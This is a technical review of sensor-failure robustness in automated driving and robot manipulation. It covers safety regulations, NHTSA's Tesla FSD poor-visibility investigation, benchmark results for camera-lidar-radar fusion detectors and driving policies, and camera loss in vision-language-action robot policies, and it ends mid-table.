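In *ADS* (2026), the engineering standards body SAE objected that the UN text does not define an unsafe stopping place or require a report when a vehicle stops in one. A car that stops in a fast lane could therefore count as having reached the required condition.

Under China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a car that normally relies on a person as backup must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside if that person doesn't take over. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

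Older UN rules cover systems that depend more on a driver. UN Regulation 157 applies to automated lane keeping, in which the driver must be ready to take over on request. The Council of the EU listed it among the regulations that the forum might amend in June 2026. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance. It keeps the driver in control and allows for the possibility that the system may not recognise some environmental conditions, so the driver has to notice the failures that the software misses.

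Reporting rules can also miss silent faults. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a reporting requirement for test vehicles that covers degradation as well as malfunction, but only when the test driver takes over in response. If neither the system nor the driver notices a degraded sensor, this requirement produces no report.

### Tesla's detection of poor visibility

The best-documented case of a deployed system failing to notice degraded sensing comes from an investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies entirely on cameras. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains that Tesla developed a degradation detection system when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. The system is supposed to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras.

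NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's driving system in October 2024 after four crashes and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, and concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The full number of crashes is probably higher than nine, since NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

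In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due on 12 August. The agency asked for the training data, thresholds, and counts of correct and false detections for two detection components, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. It also asked for the delay between an obstruction coming into view and the system recognising it, and the further delays before the alert and before disengagement. A detector that catches most obstructions could still be useless if those delays were too long.

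Several of the agency's questions concern false alarms. It asked how Tesla had reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real cases. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

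## What happens in driving when a camera, lidar or radar fails

Most studies of sensor loss in driving run an object detector on recorded drives, remove a sensor, and count how many road users the detector still finds. A few let the system steer without the sensor, in a simulator or on a real street, and record how far it gets. The detection studies give more precise numbers, but a recorded car follows the path its driver took no matter what the detector misses, so they can't measure how a missed object changes the drive.

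### How a missing lidar spoils the camera's features

Much of the detection work builds on BEVFusion, a name that two research groups gave to similar detectors. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, set out how one of them works:

1. An image network turns each camera picture into a grid of features.
2. For each cell of that grid, the network estimates the probability of each of several distances, and spreads the cell's features along the line of sight in those proportions.
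3. The network adds up the features in each vertical column, which leaves a bird's-eye-view grid for the cameras.
4. A separate network divides the lidar's points into small boxes, computes features for each box, and flattens them into a second grid in the same way.
5. The detector joins the two grids cell by cell, and a convolutional network mixes them.
6. Output layers compute the centre, size, orientation and speed of each object.

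The mixing network in step 5 learned its weights with real lidar features in every example, so an empty lidar grid produces sums unlike any in training. The network's output can be useless even though the camera half of the grid is intact. Some detectors also use lidar points in step 2 to estimate how far away each image feature is. If the lidar fails, these detectors can put camera features in the wrong cells, making the camera grid wrong even before step 5.

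Most of these studies use nuScenes and score detectors out of 100 in two ways. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector finds objects of ten types without reporting false ones. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) is half mAP and half accuracy in position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes.

In *MetaBEV*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that BEVFusion scored 71.4 NDS with both sensors and about 7 without lidar, while a version trained on cameras alone scored 41.2. Measured against the camera-only version, about 30 points of the drop came from missing information and another 34 from poor use of the cameras. MetaBEV replaces step 5 with attention, which collects features from whichever grids are present, and is trained with both sensors or either one alone, chosen at random. It scored 42.6 without lidar and 69.2 without cameras.

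Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2023), in *UniBEV*, averaged the two grids instead of joining them. A learned weight for each feature channel sets the balance between camera and lidar, and a sensor left on its own gets the full weight, so the detector never needs zeros as filler. They also retrained the older detectors under similar conditions, with random sensor removal for all of them. These are the mAP scores:

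| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEVFusion | 58.7 | 49.1 | 22.6 |
| MetaBEV | 62.5 | 57.8 | 25.9 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| UniBEV trained on one sensor | – | 57.8 | 36.9 |

UniBEV's score fell by 29.2 points without lidar. A specialist model trained only on cameras scored just 1.9 points higher than UniBEV did without lidar, so nearly all of the drop came from missing information. MetaBEV scored 11 points below the same specialist, so randomly removing sensors during training wasn't enough on its own to match it. However, Wang and colleagues had to rebuild MetaBEV from its published description because its code wasn't available.

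### Giving the cameras a path of their own

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, present Grace-BEV, an add-on for detectors of the BEVFusion type. It computes two camera grids, one that uses lidar points to place the image features and one that doesn't. A small network called a router takes the average and maximum of the lidar features and computes a mixing weight α between 0 and 1:

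$$F_{\text{camera}}=\alpha\,F_{\text{guided}}+(1-\alpha)\,F_{\text{unguided}}$$

A fusion block then joins this mixture to the lidar grid and multiplies every value by a learned weight between 0 and 1, which can reduce the influence of damaged features.

Training has three stages. First, the unguided path starts from a camera-only detector and trains alone. Next, the router and fusion block train while the sensor networks stay fixed. Finally, everything trains together at a very low learning rate. In the last two stages, half the examples have both sensors, a quarter have no lidar and a quarter have no cameras.

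Zhang and colleagues tested it on nuScenes-R, a version of nuScenes with simulated sensor faults. The table gives mAP, and "no cameras" means all six views are missing.

| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEVFusion (MIT version) | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| The same, with random removal only | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| The same, with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
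| BEVFusion (AD version) | 68.1 | 0.0 | 57.3 |
| The same, with Grace-BEV | 69.2 | 34.7 | 65.7 |
| GraphBEV | 68.9 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| The same, with Grace-BEV | 69.3 | 34.2 | 64.2 |
| UniBEV | 63.2 | 33.5 | 57.1 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 62.1 |

The camera-only detector from the first training stage scored 32.6, almost the same as the full system without lidar. CMT and MEFormer, which use transformers to gather features for each candidate object, scored 38 and 41 without lidar. The cameras evidently provide more information than this detector uses, so part of the remaining loss might be recoverable. Grace-BEV's advantage is its small overhead of 1.2 million parameters and, on an A100 processor, about 0.05 milliseconds per frame.

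In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the lidar and forced the trained system to use only one camera grid at a time. It scored 0.0 with the lidar-guided grid and 31.6 with the unguided grid, compared with 32.8 with the learned router. Having a camera path that worked without lidar therefore mattered most, and the router added little in this case.

With the lidar gone, the router's average α was about 0.49, yet fixing α at 0.5 gave a score of only 24.1. These two settings should score almost the same, because an empty lidar scan should produce the same router input, and therefore the same α, in every frame. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

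Both the removal rate and the order of training had large effects. Without lidar, the system scored 5.2 if lidar was never removed in training, 22.1 if it was removed from a tenth of the examples, and 32.8 if it was removed from a quarter. Removing lidar more often than that didn't help, and reducing camera removal to make room for it did harm. When Zhang and colleagues trained everything together from the start, the system scored 4.8 without lidar, but it scored only 41.6 with both sensors, so it may just have needed longer training.

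Grace-BEV also helped with partial faults. It raised the MIT version's mAP from 20.2 to 41.1 when the lidar's view was cut to 120 degrees. It also raised each detector's score by 1 to 7 points in all 25 combinations of simulated weather and severity. But in the heaviest snow the score rose only from 0.5 to 2.5, because the simulated snow damaged both the images and the lidar data, leaving no good sensor to fall back on.

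### One network for every combination

Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFUSION*, made a smaller change to BEVFusion. Their detector averages the camera and lidar grids when both are present and otherwise passes on the available grid unchanged. The same mixing network handles all three cases. Training includes every example three times, once with both sensors and once with each alone, while the sensors' encoders stay fixed.

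| nuScenes mAP | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |

Without cameras, SB-BEVFusion did about as well as the published lidar-only BEVFusion, which Ge and colleagues list at 64.7. Without lidar, it scored far below camera-only BEVFusion's 35.6. A plausible reason is that the encoders were fixed. The camera encoder had learned to supply features that lidar would complete, and SB-BEVFusion's training couldn't change that. The comparison with UniBEV isn't quite even, because UniBEV's figures match those in its own paper, where training used no data augmentation.

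The detectors differed little when sensors were degraded but still present. Essl and colleagues tested this with MultiCorrupt, which applies faults such as fog, motion blur and missing lidar beams at three severities. On average, SB-BEVFusion kept 76.8% of its NDS on clean data, UniBEV 76.6% and BEVFusion 74.9%. A detector can therefore seem almost as robust as others on degraded data and still fail when a sensor stops sending data.

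Another detector, *MambaFusion* (2026), had sensors randomly removed during 15% of its training, and it kept 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without lidar. The drop varies widely between designs, but in all these comparisons it is larger without lidar than without cameras.

### Dirty lenses and thinned scans

Kumar and colleagues tested BEVFusion as published, with no extra training. They blurred parts of the nuScenes images using dirt patterns from real car cameras, and imitated fog or rain on the lidar by deleting points at random. Soiled cameras lowered the fused detector's mAP from 68.5 to 65.7, while a camera-only detector fell from 35.6 to 20.9. The lidar results, with clean cameras where cameras are used, were as follows:

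| Lidar points deleted | 0% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lidar only | 64.7 | 62.6 | 56.9 | 48.1 | 34.1 |
| Lidar and cameras | 68.5 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 59.1 | 50.1 |

A detector using both camera and lidar still scored 14.5 points higher than the camera-only detector after losing 90% of its lidar points. Zhang and colleagues found that the same kind of detector scored zero with all the lidar points removed, so a test that stops at 90% would miss the collapse.

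Kumar and colleagues conclude that BEVFusion relies more on lidar than on cameras. The total-loss results support this, but their own comparison is uneven because it sets a partly dirty lens against a lidar missing 90% of its points. Deleting points at random is also less severe than real fog, which removes distant points first. Even so, detection of distant objects worsened most. In one example, the detector with clean cameras found an object at once, but a lidar-only detector missed it until five samples later, when the car was closer.

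### Radar

There is less evidence on radar, and the best figures on losing it still come from Mohta and colleagues. They also tried sensor dropout as a remedy, removing the camera and radar features with probability 20% each. In 10% of cases, they replaced lidar intensity, which records how strongly each laser pulse returns, with its average value.

| Measure, and input removed at test time | Specialist | Ordinary training | Sensor dropout |
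| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle detection, radar | 85.8 | 81.2 | 85.3 |
| Vehicle position error after 3 s, radar | 37.3 cm | 41.3 cm | 37.7 cm |
| Cyclist detection, camera | 72.4 | 68.9 | 71.2 |
| Pedestrian detection, lidar intensity | 87.3 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Cyclist detection, lidar intensity | 71.6 | 63.7 | 72.2 |

When radar failed, part of the network's performance loss came from using its remaining sensors poorly, and dropout recovered about nine tenths of that part. Dropout barely reduced performance when every sensor worked, whereas plain random removal had a larger effect in Zhang and colleagues' test. One likely reason for the difference is that this network never lost its lidar positions, which provide most of the geometry. Setting the camera's final features to zero worked better than passing a black image through its encoder.

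A detector that combines only cameras and radar relies mainly on the cameras. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that disturbing the images harmed object detection and distance estimates much more than disturbing the radar did. Radar returns are sparse, and the systems often filter them and weight them by confidence before fusion, so bad returns have less effect. However, these were deliberate attacks, and a radar that stops working may affect a detector quite differently from one that returns false data.

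*Boosting Instance Awareness via Cross-View Correlation with 4D Radar and Camera* (2026) tested its detector, SIFormer, with either the radar or the cameras failing completely. SIFormer uses 4D radar, which measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. Without radar, SIFormer outperformed other fusion detectors and a detector designed for cameras alone. It still performed well without cameras, while a rival with a more complicated fusion stage did badly.

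A system can also let each sensor detect objects separately and merge the results afterwards. The tracker in *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) does this and kept following objects when either sensor stopped delivering detections. Separate pipelines avoid the contamination at step 5, but false detections can still reach the merged output. In one case, a false radar detection appeared there as a person.

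### Driving with damaged sensors in simulation

Closed-loop evidence is even scarcer. Besides the race-track tests in TORCS and PolicyFuser's results in CARLA, the most detailed recent study is *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026). Its policy, VG-SAF, drives using a front camera, a lidar and a navigation goal. It addresses faults that spoil only part of a sensor's view, such as mud on one corner of a camera lens, where discarding the whole image would lose the clean part.

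During training, a program damages the sensor data in one of thirteen ways. The eight camera faults include blackout, flare, mud and motion blur, and the five lidar faults include a blocked wedge and clouds of dust. Because the program causes the damage, it can record a damage mask *M*, which is 0 where a pixel is untouched, 1 where it is destroyed, and between 0 and 1 where it is partly damaged.

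The camera and lidar networks each learn to predict an uncertainty score *V* for every location, along with their usual outputs. The mask supplies the target for the damaged copy of each image or scan:

$$\log V_{\text{target}}=\log V_{\text{clean}}+\alpha M$$

For most outputs α is 3, so the target for a destroyed pixel is about 20 times the clean value. In use there is no mask, so the network has to estimate *V* from the damaged data.

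VG-SAF then computes a weight for each cell of each sensor's feature grid:

$$A_m=\tilde t_m\,e^{-\eta_m \bar V_m},\qquad t_m=\frac{e^{-\kappa_m s_m}}{\sum_n e^{-\kappa_n s_n}},\qquad \tilde t_m=0.15+0.7\,t_m$$

The exponential is the local gate, which reduces the weight of uncertain cells. *V̄* is the highest uncertainty within the cell, and η sets how sharply the gate closes. The trust *t* divides the weight between camera and lidar. It depends on *s*, the 25th percentile of uncertainty across a sensor's cells, and κ sets the strength of that dependence. The last formula keeps each sensor's trust at or above 0.15.

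Suppose η is 0.1, κ is 0.2, and clean cells have an uncertainty of 1. If mud raises the uncertainty of a few camera cells to 20, the gate of those cells falls to 0.14, while the gate of the clean cells stays at 0.90. Since most of the picture is clean, *s* stays at 1 and the camera's trust stays at 0.5. If fog instead raises the uncertainty of every camera cell to 10, the gate of every cell falls to 0.37. The camera's trust falls to 0.14, which the floor raises to 0.25.

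The policy averages each weighted grid over space, combines the two results, and predicts four points for the car to follow. It also outputs an overall uncertainty that a separate safety controller could use.

Tao and colleagues tested VG-SAF on Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. For each route they chose one camera fault and one lidar fault, and applied the relevant one to every frame. They compared it mainly with TransFuser, in which the camera and lidar networks exchange features through attention at several stages. The table gives driving scores averaged over three runs.

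| Damaged sensor | Policy using only the damaged sensor | Fixed equal weights | TransFuser | VG-SAF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | 18.4 | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 16.8 | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | – | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

VG-SAF scored highest in every row but was still far from safe. It completed 87 to 93% of the route distance, but infractions roughly halved its score.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

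The scores don't establish that the gates caused the improvement, because Tao and colleagues report no score with clean sensors. If VG-SAF also beat TransFuser by ten points with clean sensors, the results would show that it drives better, but not necessarily that it is more robust to sensor failure.

The VG-SAF paper states that all the policies used the same training data, encoders and planning layers, but it doesn't state whether TransFuser was also trained on damaged data. VG-SAF was trained on the same thirteen kinds of fault used in the test, although the test had different routes and random seeds, and some of its faults were more severe than any in training. If TransFuser was trained only on clean data, training on faults alone could account for much of the gap between the two.

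There is also no policy that switches the damaged sensor off. The single-sensor policies appear only with their own sensor damaged, when nobody would choose them. The useful comparison is a lidar-only policy when the camera is damaged and a camera-only policy when the lidar is damaged. The lidar-only policy would run red lights, since lidar can't detect their colour. The camera-only policy could be competitive, since in Nguyen and colleagues' tests on short routes, a policy with cameras alone scored only about three points below one with cameras and lidar.

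The scores also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 7 points. VG-SAF led TransFuser in three comparisons, but none of these leads is significant at the 5% level in an unpaired t-test with three runs each.

Tao and colleagues isolated the gates in a separate test that measured how far the predicted path strayed from the correct one. With half of both sensors' data damaged, the median error was about 1.3 metres without either gate, 0.4 with the trust gate alone and 0.3 with both. This is encouraging, but the network had learned to drive with the gates on, so some of the 1.3 metres may come from the unfamiliar disturbance of turning them off. Retraining the network without the gates would be a fairer test.

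The design is weakest when a sensor fails completely. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that total loss takes the encoder outside the range where its uncertainty is informative, so the gate can no longer pick out reliable cells. They suggest adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback policy. In their figures, total lidar failure lowered trust in the lidar by 0.47, but total camera failure lowered trust in the camera by only 0.11. When both sensors were damaged, the weight on the lidar collapsed and the weight on the camera rose.

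### Faults on a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, fitted a Volkswagen Passat with software that altered the live sensor data before it reached the driving system. The car drove at 20 km/h along a 450-metre public street with curves, parked cars and no lane markings.

They tested two systems separately. One is a small neural network that steers from camera images. The other groups lidar points into obstacles by simple geometry, then plans a path around them using a map and precise satellite positioning. Neither combines camera and lidar, so the tests show how each sensor's faults affect steering but not whether a second sensor would have helped.

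The study began with 41 camera faults and 31 lidar faults, but only 36 and 20 of them could be computed fast enough to test while driving. Each test started at the highest severity and moved down only after a failure. Fifteen of the camera faults ended at least one run. Snowflakes in the image made the steering so erratic that the car could start properly only at the lowest severity. Sun glare made the car turn too little in bends, glass-like blur and JPEG compression made it turn too much, and frost and false colours mostly led to collisions with parked cars.

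Lidar faults were more consistently dangerous, and 16 of the 20 ended at least one run, usually in a collision. Six ended runs at every severity: fog, rain, misalignment, scattered false points across the scan, and two kinds of noise added to the points on nearby objects. The car completed the route with random thinning, missing patches or motion blur, even at the highest severity.

### Why a detection score does not predict a driving score

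Before the road tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues had measured each fault's effect on recorded data. For the camera they used the squared error in steering, and for the lidar the share of normal detections that survived. Some faults then turned out very differently on the street:

| Fault | Effect on recorded data | Result on the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated raindrops, camera | Average steering error 0.80 | Completed at the highest severity |
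| High-pass filter, camera | Average steering error 0.10 | Collision near the end at the highest severity |
| Random thinning, lidar | At worst, 64.7% of detections kept | Completed at the highest severity |
| Fewer beams, lidar | At worst, 64.6% of detections kept | Collision at two of three severities |
| Scattered false points, lidar | At worst, 94.7% of detections kept | Failed at all three severities |

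Across all faults, the rank correlation between recorded error and failure rate on the road was 0.56 for the camera system and 0.40 for the lidar system. None of the five camera faults with the largest recorded error were among the five with the highest failure rates.

An average detection rate can hide which detections are missing. Suppose a car passes 20 parked cars over 100 lidar scans, and all 20 should be detected in every scan. One detector misses each car in five scattered scans, and another misses the same car in all 100. Both have a detection rate of 95%. A planner that remembers the last few scans can fill the scattered gaps, but with the second detector it will drive into the car that is never detected. The lidar in these tests delivered about five scans a second, so at 20 km/h the Passat travelled about 1.1 metres between scans, and more than three metres during three misses in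 a row.

Something like this probably happened on the street. In the completed lidar runs, the system detected at least 94% of vehicles within five metres, yet Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles disappear and reappear from one scan to the next. This may have kept the planner from settling on a path. The survival rate also doesn't count false detections. A few stray points can form a false obstacle, which doesn't lower the survival rate but can make the car swerve.

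Feedback also matters, because steering errors in one direction accumulate, while errors of the same average size that alternate between left and right may largely cancel. How much error is tolerable also depends on the car's speed, the width of the gap and how cautious the planner is, none of which mAP or NDS measures. A detector that keeps half its score without lidar might be good enough for pulling over on an empty road but dangerous beside a cyclist.

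In the last part of the study, Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the camera network on its original images plus an artificially damaged copy of each. They tested both versions on the road with real wet ground, mud on the windscreen, glare and raindrops, with three runs in each condition. The retrained network completed all 12 runs and the original completed one. The images must therefore have contained enough information to drive this street, and the original network failed because it used that information badly.

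The original network also failed in all three runs with real raindrops, though it had completed its route with simulated ones at the highest severity. The real-weather route was longer, so the tests aren't identical, but passing with simulated faults clearly didn't guarantee passing with real ones. The retrained network had trained on the same street where it was tested, so its success may not extend to unfamiliar roads.

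## What happens in manipulation when vision, touch or joint sensing fails

The sensors on a robot arm overlap far less than a car's camera and lidar, which cover much the same stretch of road. The wrist camera may have the only view of the space between the fingers, and no camera measures how hard the fingers press. Losing one sensor can therefore have little effect on one task but make another almost impossible.

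### Losing a camera partway through a task

In September 2026, Jiang and colleagues introduced MAIL-Bench, which removes cameras from a simulated kitchen robot in the middle of a task. The benchmark has 18 tasks, such as opening a drawer or moving an object from the counter to the stove, with 50 fixed scenes for each. The robot has a wrist camera and two third-person cameras on its base that show the arm and the workspace.

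A policy first attempts all 900 scenes with every camera working. For each scene where it succeeds, the simulator restores the same starting state and repeats the scene nine times. Each repeat turns off the wrist camera, both third-person cameras or all three after 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the policy originally took. The cameras stay off until the end, and the policy has to replan as soon as they turn off. The main result is the share of its original successes that the policy keeps.

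Counting only solved scenes keeps a policy's general skill from distorting the measure of its robustness. However, a policy that barely solved a scene might fail on a second attempt even with all its cameras, especially if it has to replan at an unusual moment. The protocol doesn't include a repeat run that forces replanning with the cameras on, so some of the measured loss may have causes other than losing the cameras.

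Jiang and colleagues tested two VLAs, GR00T N1.5 from NVIDIA and π0.5 from Physical Intelligence. With every camera working, GR00T solved 405 scenes and π0.5 solved 362. The table gives the share of successes each model kept, averaged over the 18 tasks.

| Policy and lost cameras | Lost at 30% | Lost at 45% | Lost at 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GR00T, wrist | 16.5% | 26.7% | 37.7% |
| GR00T, third-person | 24.7% | 28.5% | 40.7% |
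| GR00T, all | 4.8% | 8.9% | 12.4% |
| π0.5, wrist | 16.5% | 21.9% | 30.7% |
| π0.5, third-person | 34.0% | 36.5% | 47.6% |
| π0.5, all | 3.8% | 8.6% | 17.6% |

On average, losing the one wrist camera reduced success more than losing both third-person cameras. In the five pick-and-place tasks, π0.5 kept 5.9% of its successes when the wrist camera was lost early and 23.9% when the third-person cameras were lost early. GR00T kept about 16% in both cases. When all three cameras were lost early, neither policy completed any pick-and-place task.

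Single tasks can go in opposite directions. These are the results for π0.5 when the loss came at 30%:

| Task | Scenes solved with all cameras | Kept without wrist camera | Kept without third-person cameras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn on the sink tap | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 28 | 0% | 61% |
| Open a stand mixer | 27 | 81% | 56% |
| Close the fridge | 23 | 70% | 9% |
| Move an object from counter to cabinet | 39 | 5% | 0% |

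GR00T showed the same contrast, keeping 0% and 50% for the tap and 57% and 17% for the fridge. Turning on a tap requires the gripper to meet a small handle, which the wrist camera shows in close-up. A fridge door is a large target, but a camera a few centimetres away probably shows little except a blank panel. Moving an object to a cabinet requires both a precise grasp and a view of the destination.

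### Training for interruptions and predicting the lost view

To make policies more robust, Jiang and colleagues developed MINT, which keeps the policy's architecture and continues training it for 30,000 steps on demonstrations in which cameras are sometimes removed. All cameras are present 60% of the time. Only the wrist camera is missing 17% of the time, only the third-person cameras are missing another 17%, and all cameras are missing the remaining 6%. In 70% of the episodes with a fault, the cameras go off between 30% and 70% of the way through and stay off. The other 30% have short gaps in the camera input. An attention mask removes a missing camera's tokens.

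When a camera fails in use, MINT also tries to predict the missing view:

- For the wrist camera, it computes the optical flow between the last two frames and continues that motion. This works while most of the change in the picture comes from the camera's own movement.
- For the third-person cameras, a world model predicts both views from earlier frames, the latest wrist image and the planned actions. It also predicts the wrist view, which the system can compare with the real one.
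- If all the cameras fail, no real image remains for checking a world model, so MINT uses optical flow.

If a predicted view fails a check, it stays off for the rest of the episode, and the policy continues with that camera masked. The world model fails a check if its predicted wrist image differs too much from the real one, if the predicted scene changes too much or barely changes while the robot moves, or if its inputs are too unlike its training data. Its predictions also end after 64 control steps, or 3.2 seconds.

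Optical flow has a looser safeguard. One of its limits is 15 cm of wrist movement, but the checks begin only after 64 steps, or 3.2 seconds. An arm can move much further than 15 cm by then, so a bad wrist prediction could misdirect the policy for some time before the system withdraws it.

The next table compares each policy before and after MINT, with the cameras lost at 30%. The overall score averages the success rate with all cameras and the nine shares kept.

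| Policy and tasks | Success with all cameras | Kept without wrist | Kept without third-person | Kept without any | Change in overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GR00T, pick-and-place | 73.2% → 72.4% | 16.3% → 42.3% | 16.5% → 62.2% | 0% → 5.3% | +0.229 |
| GR00T, small appliances | 29.0% → 45.0% | 15.3% → 49.3% | 24.5% → 60.2% | 11.0% → 30.7% | +0.260 |
| GR00T, fixtures and navigation | 38.6% → 49.7% | 17.8% → 45.0% | 30.8% → 33.5% | 2.9% → 7.6% | +0.168 |
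| π0.5, pick-and-place | 63.6% → 68.8% | 5.9% → 2.7% | 23.9% → 57.4% | 0% → 2.5% | +0.154 |
| π0.5, small appliances | 25.7% → 33.3% | 27.0% → 29.1% | 29.1% → 51.3% | 6.5% → 21.8% | +0.119 |
| π0.5, fixtures and navigation | 36.0% → 41.4% | 15.1% → 13.1% | 45.3% → 42.8% | 4.3% → 9.3% | +0.023 |

MINT improved GR00T almost everywhere but helped π0.5 much less, and not at all when the wrist camera was lost early. On fixtures, π0.5's only clear-looking gain came when the wrist camera was lost late, where the share of success it kept rose from 35.5% to 52.8%. Most of that rise comes from a single scene. With MINT, π0.5 solved one of the 50 navigation scenes and solved it again without the wrist camera. This counts as keeping 100% on that task, which adds 14 points to the seven-task average. The original policy solved no navigation scenes, which the scoring treats as keeping 0%.

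The cabinet task helps show whether a policy fails because the remaining inputs lack information or because it uses them poorly. Without third-person cameras, π0.5 kept none of its 39 successes, but with MINT it kept 67%, so the wrist view and the robot's other inputs must usually have been enough. Without the wrist camera, π0.5 kept only 5% even with MINT, but GR00T with MINT kept 71% of its own successes. The third-person views therefore usually contain enough information too, but π0.5 had not learned to use it.

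### What produced the improvement

Jiang and colleagues trained two more versions of GR00T to separate the effects of MINT's parts. One received the same amount of further training with every camera present and used MINT's predictions. The other was trained with missing cameras but did not use the predictions.

| Version of GR00T | Success with all cameras | Kept without wrist, lost at 30% | Kept without third-person, lost at 30% | Kept without any, lost at 30% | Overall score |
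| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 45.0% | 16.5% | 24.7% | 4.8% | 0.246 |
| Ordinary further training, with prediction | 53.2% | 29.4% | 31.6% | 7.9% | 0.351 |
| Training with missing cameras, no prediction | 54.0% | 41.2% | 40.5% | 15.1% | 0.438 |
| MINT | 54.4% | 45.7% | 50.4% | 14.7% | 0.462 |

When every camera works, there is nothing to predict, and ordinary further training alone raised success from 45.0% to 53.2%. MINT reached 54.4%, so practice with missing cameras contributed little to this improvement. Such practice helped much more when cameras failed. Of two versions that both used prediction, the one trained with missing cameras scored 0.111 higher overall.

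Prediction added another 0.024, with a 95% interval of 0.008 to 0.044. It helped most after an early loss of the third-person view and had no consistent effect when all vision failed. The world model needs an extra 9.2 GiB of graphics memory, and each prediction takes about 40 times as much computation as a GR00T action query. Jiang and colleagues report no matching control for π0.5, so its overall gain of 0.091 may come partly from the extra training.

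MINT also ran on a real AgiBot G2 robot with a head camera and a wrist camera, after fine-tuning on 203 successful demonstrations. The four tasks were putting a cube in a drawer, putting a cube in a bowl, placing a cup on a plate and stacking cups. With ten trials per task and condition, MINT beat the ordinary GR00T policy under every kind of camera loss and did no worse with all cameras working. In one drawer trial, the head camera shut off at step 50, and the robot still grasped the cube, dropped it in and closed the drawer. Ten trials are too few to measure small differences on a single task.

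### A masked view and a black image

How the software represents a missing camera can affect performance as much as losing the camera does. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *See What Matters* with GridS, a method that speeds up VLAs by compressing each image from 256 tokens to as few as one. They trained policies on a front camera and a wrist camera, then tested them with only the wrist camera from the start, either masking the front camera's tokens or replacing its image with a black one. The table gives success rates on the four groups of LIBERO tasks.

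| Tasks | Uncompressed, masked | Uncompressed, black image | GridS with 16 tokens, masked | GridS with 16 tokens, black image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 66% | 62% | 92% | 82% |
| Object | 88% | 84% | 92% | 92% |
| Goal | 76% | 62% | 94% | 68% |
| Long | 30% | 18% | 70% | 44% |

Masking did at least as well as a black image in every comparison. For GridS, success was 26 points lower with the black image than with masking on both the Goal and Long tasks. Masking and the black image remove the same information, so this difference comes entirely from the black image's tokens, which still take up attention.

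Feng and colleagues attribute the advantage of GridS to compression, which they say makes the policy less dependent on one viewpoint. Their follow-up complicates this explanation, because success on the Object tasks with black images was 90.2% with four tokens per view, 25.0% with ten and 95.0% with 32. They suggest that some token counts suit a symmetrical arrangement of sampling points better than others, but leave the cause open. The 16-token version scored 92% in one table and 84.8% in another under what appears to be the same condition, so chance explains some of the variation, but it is unlikely to explain a 70-point difference.

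Performance with all cameras working did not predict these failures. With a single token per view, GridS solved 99.0% of the Object tasks using both cameras but 1.8% using only the wrist camera.

### When the reported arm position is wrong

A robot's policy may receive the arm's position from proprioception as an input, and a lower-level controller uses that position to carry out the policy's commands. An error in the position has very different effects on the policy and the controller.

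In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the hardware in LIBERO simulations but kept the tasks the same. They tested eight VLAs on all four task groups, with 500 episodes per condition. In one test, they added random errors to the hand position and orientation reported to the policy, while the controller still had the true values. With typical errors of 10 mm and 2 degrees, average success was 93.1%, compared with 93.2% normally.

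Some of this robustness is trivial. Two of the models, NORA and MolmoAct, don't take the arm's position as input. Several others receive it but hardly use it. Even with errors of 50 mm and 8 degrees in the arm's position, the first action from π0.5 changed by no more than it normally varies between runs. Only X-VLA's success fell much, by 19.9 points. It outputs absolute hand positions, so it needs an accurate starting point.

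Cui and colleagues also gave the policy OpenVLA-OFT random or frozen position reports on the Spatial tasks, and its success stayed at about 97%. They then put the position errors into the controller's own estimate instead:

| Typical position error | Success with error in the policy's input | Success with error in the controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
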